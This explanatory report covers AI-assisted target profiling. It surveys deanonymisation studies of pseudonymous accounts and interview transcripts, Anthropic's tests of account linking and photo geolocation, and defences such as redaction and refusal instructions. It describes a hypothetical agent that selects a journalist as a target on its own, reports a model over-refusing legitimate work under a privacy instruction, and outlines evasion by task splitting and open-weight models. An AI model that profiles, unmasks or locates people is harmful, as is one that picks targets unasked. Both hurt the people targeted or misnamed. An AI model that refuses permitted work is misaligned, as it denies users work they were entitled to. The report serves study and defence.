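# Target profiling and operational planning by AI systems: what has been demonstrated, what is in use, and how it can be detected

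## What target profiling, operational planning and autonomy mean

Target profiling means collecting and connecting information about a person or an organisation in order to act against them. Operational planning means choosing the targets, steps, timing and means of a real-world action, and revising them as results come in. Spies, armies, police forces, private investigators and stalkers have always done both. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do some of the searching, reading and planning for them. It is hard to establish how much of this work the models can do against real people, who don't cooperate.

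The term "target profiling" also has a legitimate use. *Automated Target Profiling* (Soler, Dawson and Colina, 2025) describes a web application that collects a person's public material from Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn, runs face recognition on the pictures, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to write a report on the results. The paper presents the application as a cybersecurity tool, but the same steps would produce a profile of anyone.

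### What a targeter does

CIA recruitment notices show what this work involves when people do it. *Open Source Targeter* (2024) describes a job for people with research skills and a foreign language who can turn publicly available information into leads for the agency's operations. Intelligence drawn from information that is public or that anyone can buy is called open-source intelligence. Another notice (CIA, 2025) is for targeting officers, who identify the people, relationships and organisations with access to information the agency wants. They also help to plan and carry out the operations that follow, so their job combines profiling and planning.

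Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a set of tests by the company that makes the Claude models, divides the targeter's core job into finding and fixing. Finding means working out who or what is of interest and why they matter. Fixing means establishing where they are and when, precisely enough to watch them further or disrupt what they are doing. The U.S. Army's *Targeting* (2015), a manual for commanders and their staffs, already listed these as the first two steps of a longer sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

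In an invented example, a mining company pays a contractor to stop a journalist, Marta Lind, from writing about it. Finding her means establishing that a byline, an anonymous account that posts about the mine and a name on an old conference programme all belong to one woman, and then working out whom she talks to. Discovering the real identity behind a pseudonymous account or record is called deanonymisation. Fixing her means learning that she spends Thursday mornings in a particular café. Planning means choosing what to do there, such as having someone approach her or photograph whoever sits opposite her, and deciding who does it, when, and what happens if she doesn't turn up.

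When targets hide among civilians, the U.S. Army allows days or even weeks for the finding stage alone, because staff have to map the person's network as well as identify the person. No single source provides all of this information. Intercepted signals may locate a target without showing who it is, an aerial camera can follow a man without identifying him, and an informant may know what he intends but not exactly where he is. Staff have to combine these sources, and according to the manual, the quality of the result depends on the resources, mainly people, that a unit puts in. Planning also feeds back into finding, because staff have to ask whether acting against this person would achieve anything or whether his network would simply replace him.

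### Labour cost as a protection

All that labour is expensive, and Anthropic argues that the expense, more than secrecy, is much of what protects people from this kind of targeting. The data that would expose an ordinary person is often free online, cheap to buy or already in some agency's files, but agencies have not had analysts to spare for reading it.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a Supreme Court case about police who tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) measures this practical protection in dollars. Tailing a driver covertly takes about five cars with an agent in each, at a combined $275 an hour, or $184,800 over 28 days. That is 770 times the cost of using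 a GPS device for the same period, which is about $240, made up of $40 in service fees and four hours of agents' time to fit and remove it. Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb for courts that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy once it cuts the cost tenfold, though they admit that the number is somewhat arbitrary.

Bankston and Soltani counted only the cost of acquiring location data, not the hours someone spends reviewing it. GPS made collection nearly free, but analysts still had to be paid to review the data. Language models reduce the cost of that review. In one of Anthropic's tests, on simulated social media posts, a typical file ran to about 37,000 words, which a person would need two and a half hours just to read. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model produced a complete assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic gives no human score on the same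 files, so the test doesn't show whether an analyst would have done the job better.

Anthropic expects these capabilities to benefit both individuals and small groups, who could do work they could never have staffed, and rich intelligence services, which could read the material they already hold. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) relays a case from Anthropic's investigators in which a religious affairs intelligence office in China went from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. Most people can now be profiled even if they aren't important enough to justify two weeks of an analyst's time.

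Some of the protection remains, though. Even when a dossier is easy to compile, someone has to go where the target will be, and Anthropic itself thinks that material constraints will still hold many actors back. People who leave few traces are about as hard to find as before. Bankston and Soltani want new legal limits under the Fourth Amendment to replace the practical ones that have been lost, but the amendment restrains the American government, not a mining company's contractor.

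### Four degrees of autonomy

Much of the recent concern is about agents. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line and considering each result before the next step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous, so they usually have less independence than the word suggests. It is therefore useful to ask how much the AI does, and Lind's case can illustrate four answers.

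At the lowest degree of autonomy, the AI advises. The contractor asks a model what Lind has written about the mine and who else covers the region, and it answers. He runs every search himself and decides what to believe.

Next, the AI carries out tasks that he chooses. He tells it to look for accounts in her name, then to summarise three hundred posts, then to list the people she replies to most. He reads each result before picking the next task.

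At the third degree, the AI directs the sequence of steps. The contractor gives it one goal, to learn who her sources are, and leaves it to work alone. The agent chooses what to search for, drops a lead that goes nowhere, finds that one of her contacts used to work at the mine, and shifts the inquiry to him. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that hackers are moving in this direction and now often oversee attacks instead of running them by hand.

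At the highest degree of autonomy, the AI chooses the target. The company tells an agent to improve its press coverage without mentioning Lind, and the agent concludes that she is the obstacle and begins targeting her.

Choosing a target and directing an inquiry are different powers, and a system can have one without the other. For example, a program might rank a thousand reporters by how much they harm the company and put Lind at the top. If nobody reviews the list, the program has chosen her as the target without running any searches, and people may do all the later work by hand.

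Engineers have drawn up scales of autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote control of undersea machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. These categories suit product design, but they don't show who chose the target. An observer could be watching an agent pursue someone the observer named or someone the agent selected. That difference matters to the person targeted and to anyone trying to work out who is responsible.

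When the agent proposes Lind and the contractor clicks yes, it is hard to say who chose her. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of computer systems, gives a usable rule for this. It classifies a system by the strongest thing the system does without a new human decision. By that rule, the choice is the contractor's only if he really decided something when he clicked. If Lind is the fortieth name that morning and he has stopped reading them, he probably didn't. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists meaningless approvals among the open problems for agents that ask before they act.

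### Four levels of evidence

The evidence that an AI system works, as distinct from how much it does, comes at four levels. First, a model succeeds in a test, such as linking the accounts of a made-up journalist. Second, a real actor tries to use a model this way, as when an AI provider discovers that a contractor has been using its model to investigate Lind. Third, the actor achieves the intended effect, as when the contractor identifies Lind's source and the company sacks him. Fourth, the AI achieves that effect with no human direction between the goal and the sacking.

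A result at one level does not establish the next. Success on made-up accounts doesn't show that anyone is using the model that way, and the testers chose the conditions and knew the right answers. Anthropic calls its account-linking results suggestive because the simulated posts are not fully realistic. A log of the contractor's requests shows what he wanted, but he may have identified the wrong man or given up. If the source did lose his job, the contractor, not the model, may have spotted the decisive clue. Success in real use also doesn't show that the model would do well in a test, because a patient person who checks everything can get results from a model that would do badly in one.

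Demonstrated capability is success in a test whose conditions the testers control. Operational capability is success against real, uncooperative targets, often enough for an actor to rely on it. A single case, such as one source being sacked, is not enough to establish operational capability.

Uplift is what an actor achieves with AI beyond what the same actor would achieve without it. Even repeated successes would not establish uplift, because the contractor might have succeeded without the model, given a search engine and another week. Measuring uplift requires comparing similar people doing the same task with and without the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that its targeting tests do not measure it directly.

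### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose the company runs a system over all 20,000 of its employees to find those who talk to journalists, and ten of them do. The base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the population searched, is then one in 2,000. The system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the other employees.

But the system also wrongly flags one per cent of the other 19,990 people, or about 200. The manager gets a list of 209 names, of which nine are right. Recall, the share of true cases that the system finds, is 9/10, or 90%. Precision, the share of the system's claims that are right, is 9/209, or about 4%.

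If the same system is run on a shortlist of 50 employees who had access to the leaked documents, including all ten talkers, it again finds nine. With a 1% error rate, it wrongly flags an average of 0.4 of the other forty people. Precision is now about 96%, although the system is no better than before, because there were far fewer people it could wrongly flag. A precision figure from a test therefore means little unless the reader also knows how many wrong candidates the test contained.

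Testers often fold the two measures into a single score, F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is low if either measure is low. For the whole company it comes to about 0.08, and for the shortlist about 0.93.

A firm with two investigators can't do much with an inaccurate list of 209 names. If a model can investigate each person for very little money, the list becomes a usable first pass, and the firm ends up investigating 200 people who never spoke to a reporter.

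### Who investigates

Much of what outsiders know about real use comes from threat-intelligence teams, which identify hostile actors and their methods and may work for an AI provider, another company or a state body. A provider's team starts from activity on the provider's own platform. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the company's team, the team first detects suspicious activity, then investigates it, attributes it to someone where the evidence allows, bans the accounts and strengthens the defences. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, and says that Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

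A team like this can see what the contractor asked for, but is much less likely to learn whether Lind's source lost his job. It can also miss the contractor altogether if he uses task splitting, which means dividing a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. The same can happen if he uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download and run themselves, because the developer then has no log to read and no account to ban. The open-weight models that Anthropic tested performed worse than the best closed ones but were still good enough at targeting to worry the company.

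Targeted organisations use their own investigators or hire a security firm. Lind's newspaper might notice a strange login attempt, or an email containing more detail about her than a stranger should have, but be unable to tell whether a model or a diligent human was behind it. Police and state services have legal powers to seize the contractor's laptop and demand records from the companies he used, though usually only once they have a reason to suspect him. State services both investigate targeting and do it themselves. In a single notice, the CIA says it wants its targeting officers to help disrupt counterintelligence threats and to find people for its own operations.

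## Experiments on identifying the people behind pseudonymous accounts

Finding a person often starts with an account that doesn't give a real name. In the invented case of Marta Lind, the contractor wants to know who runs an anonymous account that posts about the mine. Several research groups have measured how often a language model can correctly identify the person behind such an account, or the person speaking in an interview with the names removed. In most of these experiments, the researchers chose people they knew could be found, so the success rates are probably higher than a contractor would get with ordinary accounts.

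### From film ratings to ordinary text

Researchers knew long before language models that a few harmless facts can identify a person. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their program compared lists of ratings, gave extra weight to films that few people had rated, and named the closest match only if it was close enough. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) builds on this attack and identifies its need for structured data as its main limit. Both datasets have to list the same kind of fact in the same form, and forum posts don't do this.

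An agent can now repeat the Netflix attack from plain instructions. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents a pool of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users and a few ratings from one of them, after shifting about half of the ratings by a star and moving the dates by up to three weeks. With eight ratings, the agents and the old algorithm all found the right user 97 to 99% of the time. With only two, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for the algorithm. Claude 4.5 scored 53%, with results that varied widely between samples, often because it did not choose between several plausible candidates.

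Language models also made free text usable. In 2023, as Lermen and colleagues recount, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer someone's location, occupation and income from their online comments. This attribute inference produces facts about a person but not their name. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) extended this work with AutoProfiler, a system of four agents that plan the inquiry, collect posts, extract personal details and reconcile contradictions. They tested it on 300 invented users with known attributes. Using GPT-4, it got age right 81% of the time, location 88% and occupation 95%, compared with 69%, 80% and 74% for Staab's method with the same model. In a test on Twitter users, a profile cost about 59 cents and took 30 seconds, compared with roughly an hour for a person.

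Du and colleagues also ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users and kept an average of 86 attributes for each. The users' true attributes were unknown, so two of the researchers checked 1,000 inferences by hand. They agreed with every inference that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. This shows that those inferences followed from the posts, though the posts themselves may not have been true.

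To test whether attributes lead to a name, the team took the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles and entered their attributes into LinkedIn's search filters. This left fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender narrowed the results to a single person. AutoProfiler had also inferred that user's marital status and a past family trauma. The team reports a much higher identification rate, 85 to 95%, for verified Twitter accounts, but in that test they told GPT-4 that the profile described a well-known public figure and let it name the person from memory, so the result is weak evidence about people who aren't famous.

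*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models that can browse the web could infer people's age group, gender, social class and politics when given only their usernames on X. For 1,384 people who had stated these facts in a 2018 survey, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were right more than half the time on everything except o3's guesses about politics. That is a low standard, since the participants' median age was 33 and a program that answered "25 to 64" for everybody would probably meet it on age.

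The same researchers created 48 accounts of their own, and X suspended 21 of them. The models still gave answers for the suspended accounts, which showed only a name and a picture, and did about as well on gender and politics as before. Some answers that seem to come from reading a profile are therefore probably guesses based on a first name.

### An agent that searches the web

To test whether a profile can identify a person, researchers need pseudonymous accounts whose owners they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn page in their public bio. They had a language model summarise each user's posts and remove names, handles, personal websites and code repositories. The summaries still included employers, universities, interests and the names of colleagues. An agent with web search then tried to identify each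 user, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

The agent named the right person for 226 of the 338 Hacker News users (67%) and the wrong person for 25, a precision of 90%. It did less well in two smaller tests on Reddit users. The table below gives Lermen and colleagues' results for all their agent tests. Their Hacker News figures leave one user unaccounted for.

| Group | People | Right | Wrong | No name given |
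|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 |
| Reddit users in academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Reddit users in a careers forum | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 |

Identifying people depends heavily on what they write. On the careers forum, many users' posts contained only generic comments about software engineering once the team had removed the direct identifiers.

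The scientists in the last row were a more realistic target because Anthropic had actually tried to hide their identities. In December 2025 it released 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 scientists who mentioned a published work and had an agent search for it. Each search took about four minutes and cost under 50 cents. The agent reported seven matches with the highest confidence, and Li accepted six after comparing the transcripts with the publications. Some of the matched works were dissertations, which have a single author, but a match to a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee to a short list.

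Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research in interviews. Their agent named 11. They judged nine of these identifications correct and rejected the other two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic record. Ko and colleagues also confirmed the identities of six scientists, but they can't tell whether these are the same six that Li confirmed. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these counts against a list of the people interviewed.

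In October 2026, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. The first pass returned a confident answer for 124 of them, but in 60 of those cases the model had only found Anthropic's published dataset. The researchers then repeated the search and kept a name only if the same person came back in at least three of four runs. Of the 72 transcripts that entered this check from the direct searches, 30 failed. The remaining 42, plus one case from a separate procedure, gave 43 people, or 3.4% of the interviews. These identifications may still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake across runs.

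### Matching tens of thousands of accounts

Using a separate agent for each target gives a single result per person, and the attacker can't adjust how cautious the agent is. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a method that compares collections of profiles. They started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A stalker who knows someone's name and wants to find their pseudonymous account faces the same task.

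The method has four stages. In the extract stage, a language model summarizes each user's posts as a short biography. In the search stage, software turns every biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and picks the 100 accounts whose embeddings are closest to the target's. In the reason stage, a cheap model selects the best match from the 100, or none, and a stronger model checks the selected pair. In the calibrate stage, each remaining match gets a confidence score, and the attacker discards those below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff produces fewer names, but a larger share of them are correct.

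This makes it possible to compare how many people each version finds at the same precision. The table gives the recall Lermen and colleagues report.

| Method | At 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix attack, adapted to careers | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

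At 99% precision, search alone identifies about 43 of the 987 people, and adding reasoning raises that to about 445 (45.1%). Reasoning helps most when the attacker needs high precision, because an embedding can show that two biographies are similar but is poor at distinguishing one person from two similar people. The 45.1% figure is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers report a recall of 33.0% in their analysis of pool sizes, for the same 89,000 candidates at the same precision, and don't explain the difference.

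Another experiment shows the effect of calibration more clearly. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comment histories in two, with a year's gap between the halves, and tried to match 5,000 earlier halves to a pool of 10,000 later ones. At 99% precision, search found 16.0% of the matches, and having a model choose among the top 15 candidates raised this share to 20.3%. For calibration, they ran a tournament in which a model repeatedly judged which of two proposed matches was more plausible. Ranking the matches this way raised the share to 38.4%.

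The tournament needs a large batch of targets, so it suits someone trying to identify a whole forum's users better than someone looking for one person. It also did worse than plain confidence scores in one test, on people who discuss films on Reddit, where the judge was a weaker model than the one that had checked the matches.

The film experiment was generally harder because the method used only users' opinions of films. It identified 2.8% of 9,781 people at 99% precision. At 90% precision, it identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

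### Why the test profiles were easy

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The profiles belonged to forum users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages and so weren't hiding who they were. Deleting the link doesn't change years of posts in which they felt free to mention an employer or a home town. Splitting one account in two avoids that problem but creates another, because the account's owner had no reason to keep the two halves apart. A person with a secret second account may avoid discussing in one place what they discuss in the other.

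Hacker News and Reddit are also probably in most models' training data, so an agent may be recalling an answer that it appears to work out. Lermen and colleagues reply that results improved when the models spent more effort on reasoning, which memorization alone wouldn't explain.

Wen and Li tested this more directly. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives, and had a model write a fictional workplace interview for each, based on facts from the person's public web pages. People shown a mixture of these and the real Anthropic interviews could tell them apart only 49% of the time, no better than chance. Because the researchers knew who each transcript was based on, they could score 15 combinations of model and settings exactly.

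The best five models named the right person for 47 to 48% of the transcripts. With web search switched off, three models still identified between 15 and 28% from their training alone, so memory is a substantial part of the threat alongside search. The main difficulty for models with search was finding a result that contained the person's name. Once they found one, they identified the person 91% of the time.

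Wen and Li's scoring is slightly generous, because it allows for spelling mistakes by accepting any name similar to the true one. The threshold is loose enough that "John Sutton" would pass for "John Smith". All 822 people had also advertised themselves online, and Wen and Li warn against treating the figures as the risk for the general population. The risk also varied by profession within this group. When only confident answers are counted, the average model identified 51% of professors but 6% of actors, probably because a professor's publications point to one person, while an actor shares credits with a cast.

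Results are more mixed on material that was not created for a test. Ko and colleagues picked 40 of the search histories that AOL released without names in 2006, choosing ones with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. An agent identified ten of the people to the researchers' satisfaction. It also identified one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, which the team could confirm because the logs came from an internal group of at most 12 people. Lermen and colleagues also mention a 2024 study in which the best language models of the time struggled to name the parties in anonymised court decisions.

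### When most people cannot be found

All 338 Hacker News users in the experiment had a LinkedIn page to find. A real attacker doesn't know whether an account's owner can be found. Some people barely exist online under their own name, and others reveal too little for anyone to connect them to the account. In both cases, the correct answer is to give no name. Nobody knows the base rate, which is the share of accounts whose owners can be found.

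Lermen and colleagues didn't test their web-searching agent on people who couldn't be found, so its precision on a group that includes such people can only be estimated. This estimate assumes that the agent names a wrong person equally often whether or not a findable identity exists. In the test, it did so for 25 of 338 profiles, or 7.4%. Given 1,000 profiles, of which 100 have a findable owner, it would name about 67 of those 100 correctly and 7 wrongly. It would also name somebody for 7.4% of the other 900, adding about 67 wrong names. Only 67 of the 141 names would be right, a precision of about 47%, compared with 90% in the test. If one profile in a hundred had a findable owner, precision would be about 8%.

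The assumption could be wrong in either direction. When the right engineer can't be found, the agent may give up more often, which would keep precision higher. But it may also choose a similar engineer because there is no better match, which would lower precision.

Lermen and colleagues give a general formula for this, in which π is the share of targets who have a true match:

Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

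TPR is the recall. FMR is how often the attacker names the wrong person when the target has a match, and FPIR is how often the attacker names anyone when the target has none. In the example above, FMR and FPIR are both set to 7.4%.

The researchers could measure FPIR for the divided Reddit histories because they added 5,000 people with no match in the pool. They used only searching and reasoning, without the tournament. They calculate that even if just one target in 10,000 had a match, the method would still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. This is far better than the example suggests, because the attacker here can keep raising the cutoff as true matches get rarer, though this means missing most of the people who could be found.

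That figure depends on an error rate too small for the experiment to measure. Suppose the attacker tries to identify a million targets, of whom 100 have a match. Finding 9% of those matches gives nine right names, so 90% precision allows only one wrong name among nearly a million people. The researchers tested 5,000 targets, so even if they saw no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000. At that rate, the nine right names would come with about 600 wrong ones. If one target in ten had a match, the same error rate would add only about one wrong name for every 17 right ones.

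Identification also gets harder as the number of candidates grows, because a larger pool contains more people who resemble the target. When Lermen and colleagues enlarged the Hacker News pool from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%. Extrapolating this trend gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for a hundred million. For the divided Reddit histories, they project about 35% at a million candidates but say this extrapolation needs large margins of error.

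Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may not carry over to ordinary users, but they argue that their rate of wrong guesses should, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average person. Their argument depends heavily on calibration. In Wen and Li's tests, counting only the names that a model marked as high or very high confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six strongest combinations. But with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, "very high" answers were right 97% of the time and "high" answers only 44%. Without web search, the precision of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" answers dropped from 99% to 55%. An attacker who changes models can't know how reliable the labels are without testing them on people whose identities are already known. All 822 of Wen and Li's subjects were findable, so these precision figures would also fall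 in a population where most people aren't.

### People wrongly named

In each of its 25 wrong answers in the Hacker News test, the agent attributed years of posts to someone who didn't write them. Because the agent looks for somebody who fits, the wrong candidate probably has the right profession and lives in the right city, and anyone who checks the result quickly will see several matching facts.

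A fact that doesn't fit the candidate can expose a mistaken identification, as with the two scientists whom Lermen and colleagues rejected. But models can explain such facts away. When Wen and Li put false details into transcripts to mislead the models, several reasoning models noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and kept their candidate. They happened to be right, because the details were false. Dismissing contradictions in a genuine text would keep a wrongly identified person under suspicion.

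The model sometimes failed to give the true name even when it appeared in the search results. Wen and Li found that in 82% of these cases, the model named another specific person instead. Accuracy also varied by occupation, with 90% of confident answers about professors being right, compared with 48% of those about actors.

Li lists what could happen to interviewees who are correctly identified. Some had criticised their collaborators, some doubted their own technical skills, and some described uses of AI that their institution or a journal might forbid. Someone named by mistake will have these remarks attributed to them and will find it hard to prove that they never gave an anonymous interview. Misidentification would be worse with AOL's search histories because, as Ko and colleagues note, a name attaches to every query about illness, debt or a family crisis. In Lind's case, the contractor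 might send someone to photograph the wrong woman. The experiments end once a name is produced, so they don't measure how often an attacker would act on a wrong one.

### Defences the researchers tested

The usual way to protect a text is to mask the names of people, places and organisations. Wen and Li compared masking with five alternatives on 143 transcripts, chosen only from those that at least one model had solved, so success without any defence is much higher than in their main test. The figures are averages over 12 combinations of model and settings.

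| Defence | Right person named |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names | 62.0% |
| Paraphrasing passages that a trained model flags as identifying | 48.4% |
| Masking names, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Deleting the flagged passages | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Masking does little because a job, a project and a span of years can together identify someone without any names. After masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of the transcripts. False details work better, but they ruin the text for research. Even then, at least one model could identify 99 of the 143 people.

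The instruction to the model worked best on average, but its effects varied widely. With it, two combinations named no one, while the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more people than before. The instruction also mainly affects what the model reports. Of the responses that withheld a name, 37% came after the model had already retrieved it, and 58% still described the person, in one case in enough detail for the description to work as a search query.

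Ko and colleagues measured how much a privacy instruction interferes with legitimate work. They gave models two small tables with exactly one person in common, along with either an ordinary analysis task or an explicit request to match people. Claude 4.5 linked the person unasked in 70 to 80% of the ordinary tasks, and GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. The privacy instruction cut these rates to 7% for Claude and zero for GPT-5. When the user asked them to identify a specific person, the instruction also brought both models' linking rates close to zero, but Claude's task completion score fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because it began refusing legitimate work too. GPT-5's score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82.

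Publishers of data could also release less. Li asked Anthropic to take the interviews down, at least temporarily, and to seek consent again. The company replied that participants had agreed to publication and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by January 2026.

Lermen and colleagues suggest two defences, limits on bulk access to user data and monitoring by AI providers, but test neither. They doubt that providers could block the attack, because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which are everyday uses of these models. An instruction not to identify people also doesn't work if the attacker can remove it. Two of the five most accurate combinations in Wen and Li's main test used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, and anyone who runs their own copy of one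 of these models controls its instructions.

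## Tests of linking accounts and locating people

Once the contractor knows which accounts are Marta Lind's, he still has to find out where she is. In September 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests how the company's models could be misused, published one test of linking accounts and two of locating people, along with tests of writing drone flight software. Several other groups have also measured how well models identify where photographs were taken, so the team's result on that task can be compared with theirs.

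### Linking accounts and sorting their owners

The linking test uses posts and messages that a model wrote to imitate WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. The accounts belong to invented people, and the settings are fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. The tested model has to work out which accounts belong to the same person and sort the people into targets with access to useful information, close associates who might be useful indirectly, and everybody else. Of the 200 tasks, 68 are easy, 68 medium and 64 hard. The harder tasks have more accounts and less evidence linking them.

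Anthropic scores both tasks by F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a file contains ten true links between accounts, and a model claims eight links, of which six are right. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 0.67. A more cautious model that claims only three links, all of them right, gets an F1 of 0.46. A higher F1 doesn't always mean a more useful result, because an investigator who means to act on every link might prefer the cautious model.

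A perfect score is almost certainly out of reach because of the way Anthropic generated the data, so the company compares each model with the best score that is theoretically possible. Claude Mythos Preview came closest at all three levels of difficulty. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did about as well as the best closed models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the files contain more noise and the invented people take more care to hide. Scores for sorting people were closer together. Mythos Preview was again the best and Claude Sonnet 5 the worst, while K3 matched two stronger Claude models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. The speed is easier to interpret than the scores, since a model took 11 minutes on a file that takes a person two and a half hours to read.

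Anthropic acknowledges that the simulated posts contain redundant, artificial phrasing. This could make the test too easy, if one invented person's accounts share an odd phrase, or too hard, if all the invented people write alike. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than their scores. Lermen and colleagues used real posts in their matching experiments, but the people were unusually easy to find.

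### Six thousand photographs

For the photograph test, Anthropic used Flickr pictures that their owners had tagged with precise coordinates, and hid the coordinates from the models. It removed images that nobody could locate, such as close-ups and drawings, and balanced the rest by continent. The models had no search engine, map or other tool, so they had to rely on knowledge from their training.

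| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

Researchers in this field usually measure accuracy at several distances. *X Marks the Spot* (2026), a paper on a specialised photo-location system, lists the standard ones, from 1 km for the right street and 25 km for the right city up to 2,500 km for the right continent. It also explains that the median error is more informative than the mean, which a few guesses on the wrong continent can dominate.

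For finding a person, though, the share of guesses within 1 km matters more than the median error. Half of Mythos Preview's guesses were off by at least 37 km, its median error. A circle with that radius covers about 4,300 square kilometres, while a circle with a 1 km radius covers about three, which one person could search on foot. The median also doesn't show how close the better guesses were. A model that missed every photo by 30 km would have a lower median error than Mythos Preview but would never identify the right neighbourhood.

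Kimi K3's results show that median error can be a poor guide to how many photos a model places within 1 km. Its median error is more than twice that of Opus 5, yet it placed nearly as many photos within 1 km. Its median is almost the same as Sonnet 5's, but it placed 1.7 times as many photos within that distance. Even Mythos Preview was more than 1 km off in three guesses out of four, so a contractor with a single photo would need some way to tell whether the model's guess was within 1 km.

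The share of photos that a system places within 1 km also depends heavily on what people photograph. *PIGEON* (2023), a paper on two earlier location systems, tested one of them on both Flickr photos and Google Street View scenes. The median error was similar for both, at 383 km on one Flickr collection and 415 km on Street View, but the system placed 10.4% of those Flickr photos within 1 km and only 0.7% of the Street View scenes. This is probably partly because Flickr users keep photographing the same places. In the four older benchmark collections, 58 to 77% of the test photos were taken within 100 metres of a photo in the system's training data, compared with 8% of the Street View scenes.

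Anthropic's models may have had the same advantage. The company repeated the test with photos taken after the models were trained and got similar results, so the models were probably not recalling particular pictures. But a new photo can still show a place that appears in thousands of the photos they were trained on, which may not be true of Lind's street.

### The comparison with human players

Anthropic concludes that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Nobody has asked people to locate the same 6,000 photographs, so the comparison uses results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Street View scene and mark on a map where they think it is. *PIGEON* collected these results over 458 matches. The median error was 151 km for players in the top 0.01%, 174 km for the division below them and 1,714 km for the much weaker Gold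 Division.

The players had an advantage over the models because they could turn and move around the scene, but they were also at a disadvantage because GeoGuessr makes the rounds harder as a match goes on. *PIGEON*'s own Street View system had a median error of 44 km on randomly chosen scenes and did worse in the matches because of the harder rounds. The 151 km figure therefore probably overstates the top players' error on an ordinary scene, and it is not known how they would do on holiday photos from Flickr.

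There is better evidence that models outperform people who have had little practice. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with six volunteers who had beginner or intermediate experience of GeoGuessr. The volunteers played 380 rounds on the same Street View locations as the models. Their median error was about 1,000 km, and they named the right city 7% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, the best model on these measures, had a median error of 5 km and named the right city half the time. The 5 km figure overstates the model's precision, because every location lay within two miles of a city's central coordinates and a model that recognised the city could get within a few kilometres by marking its centre.

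### Where independent studies agree

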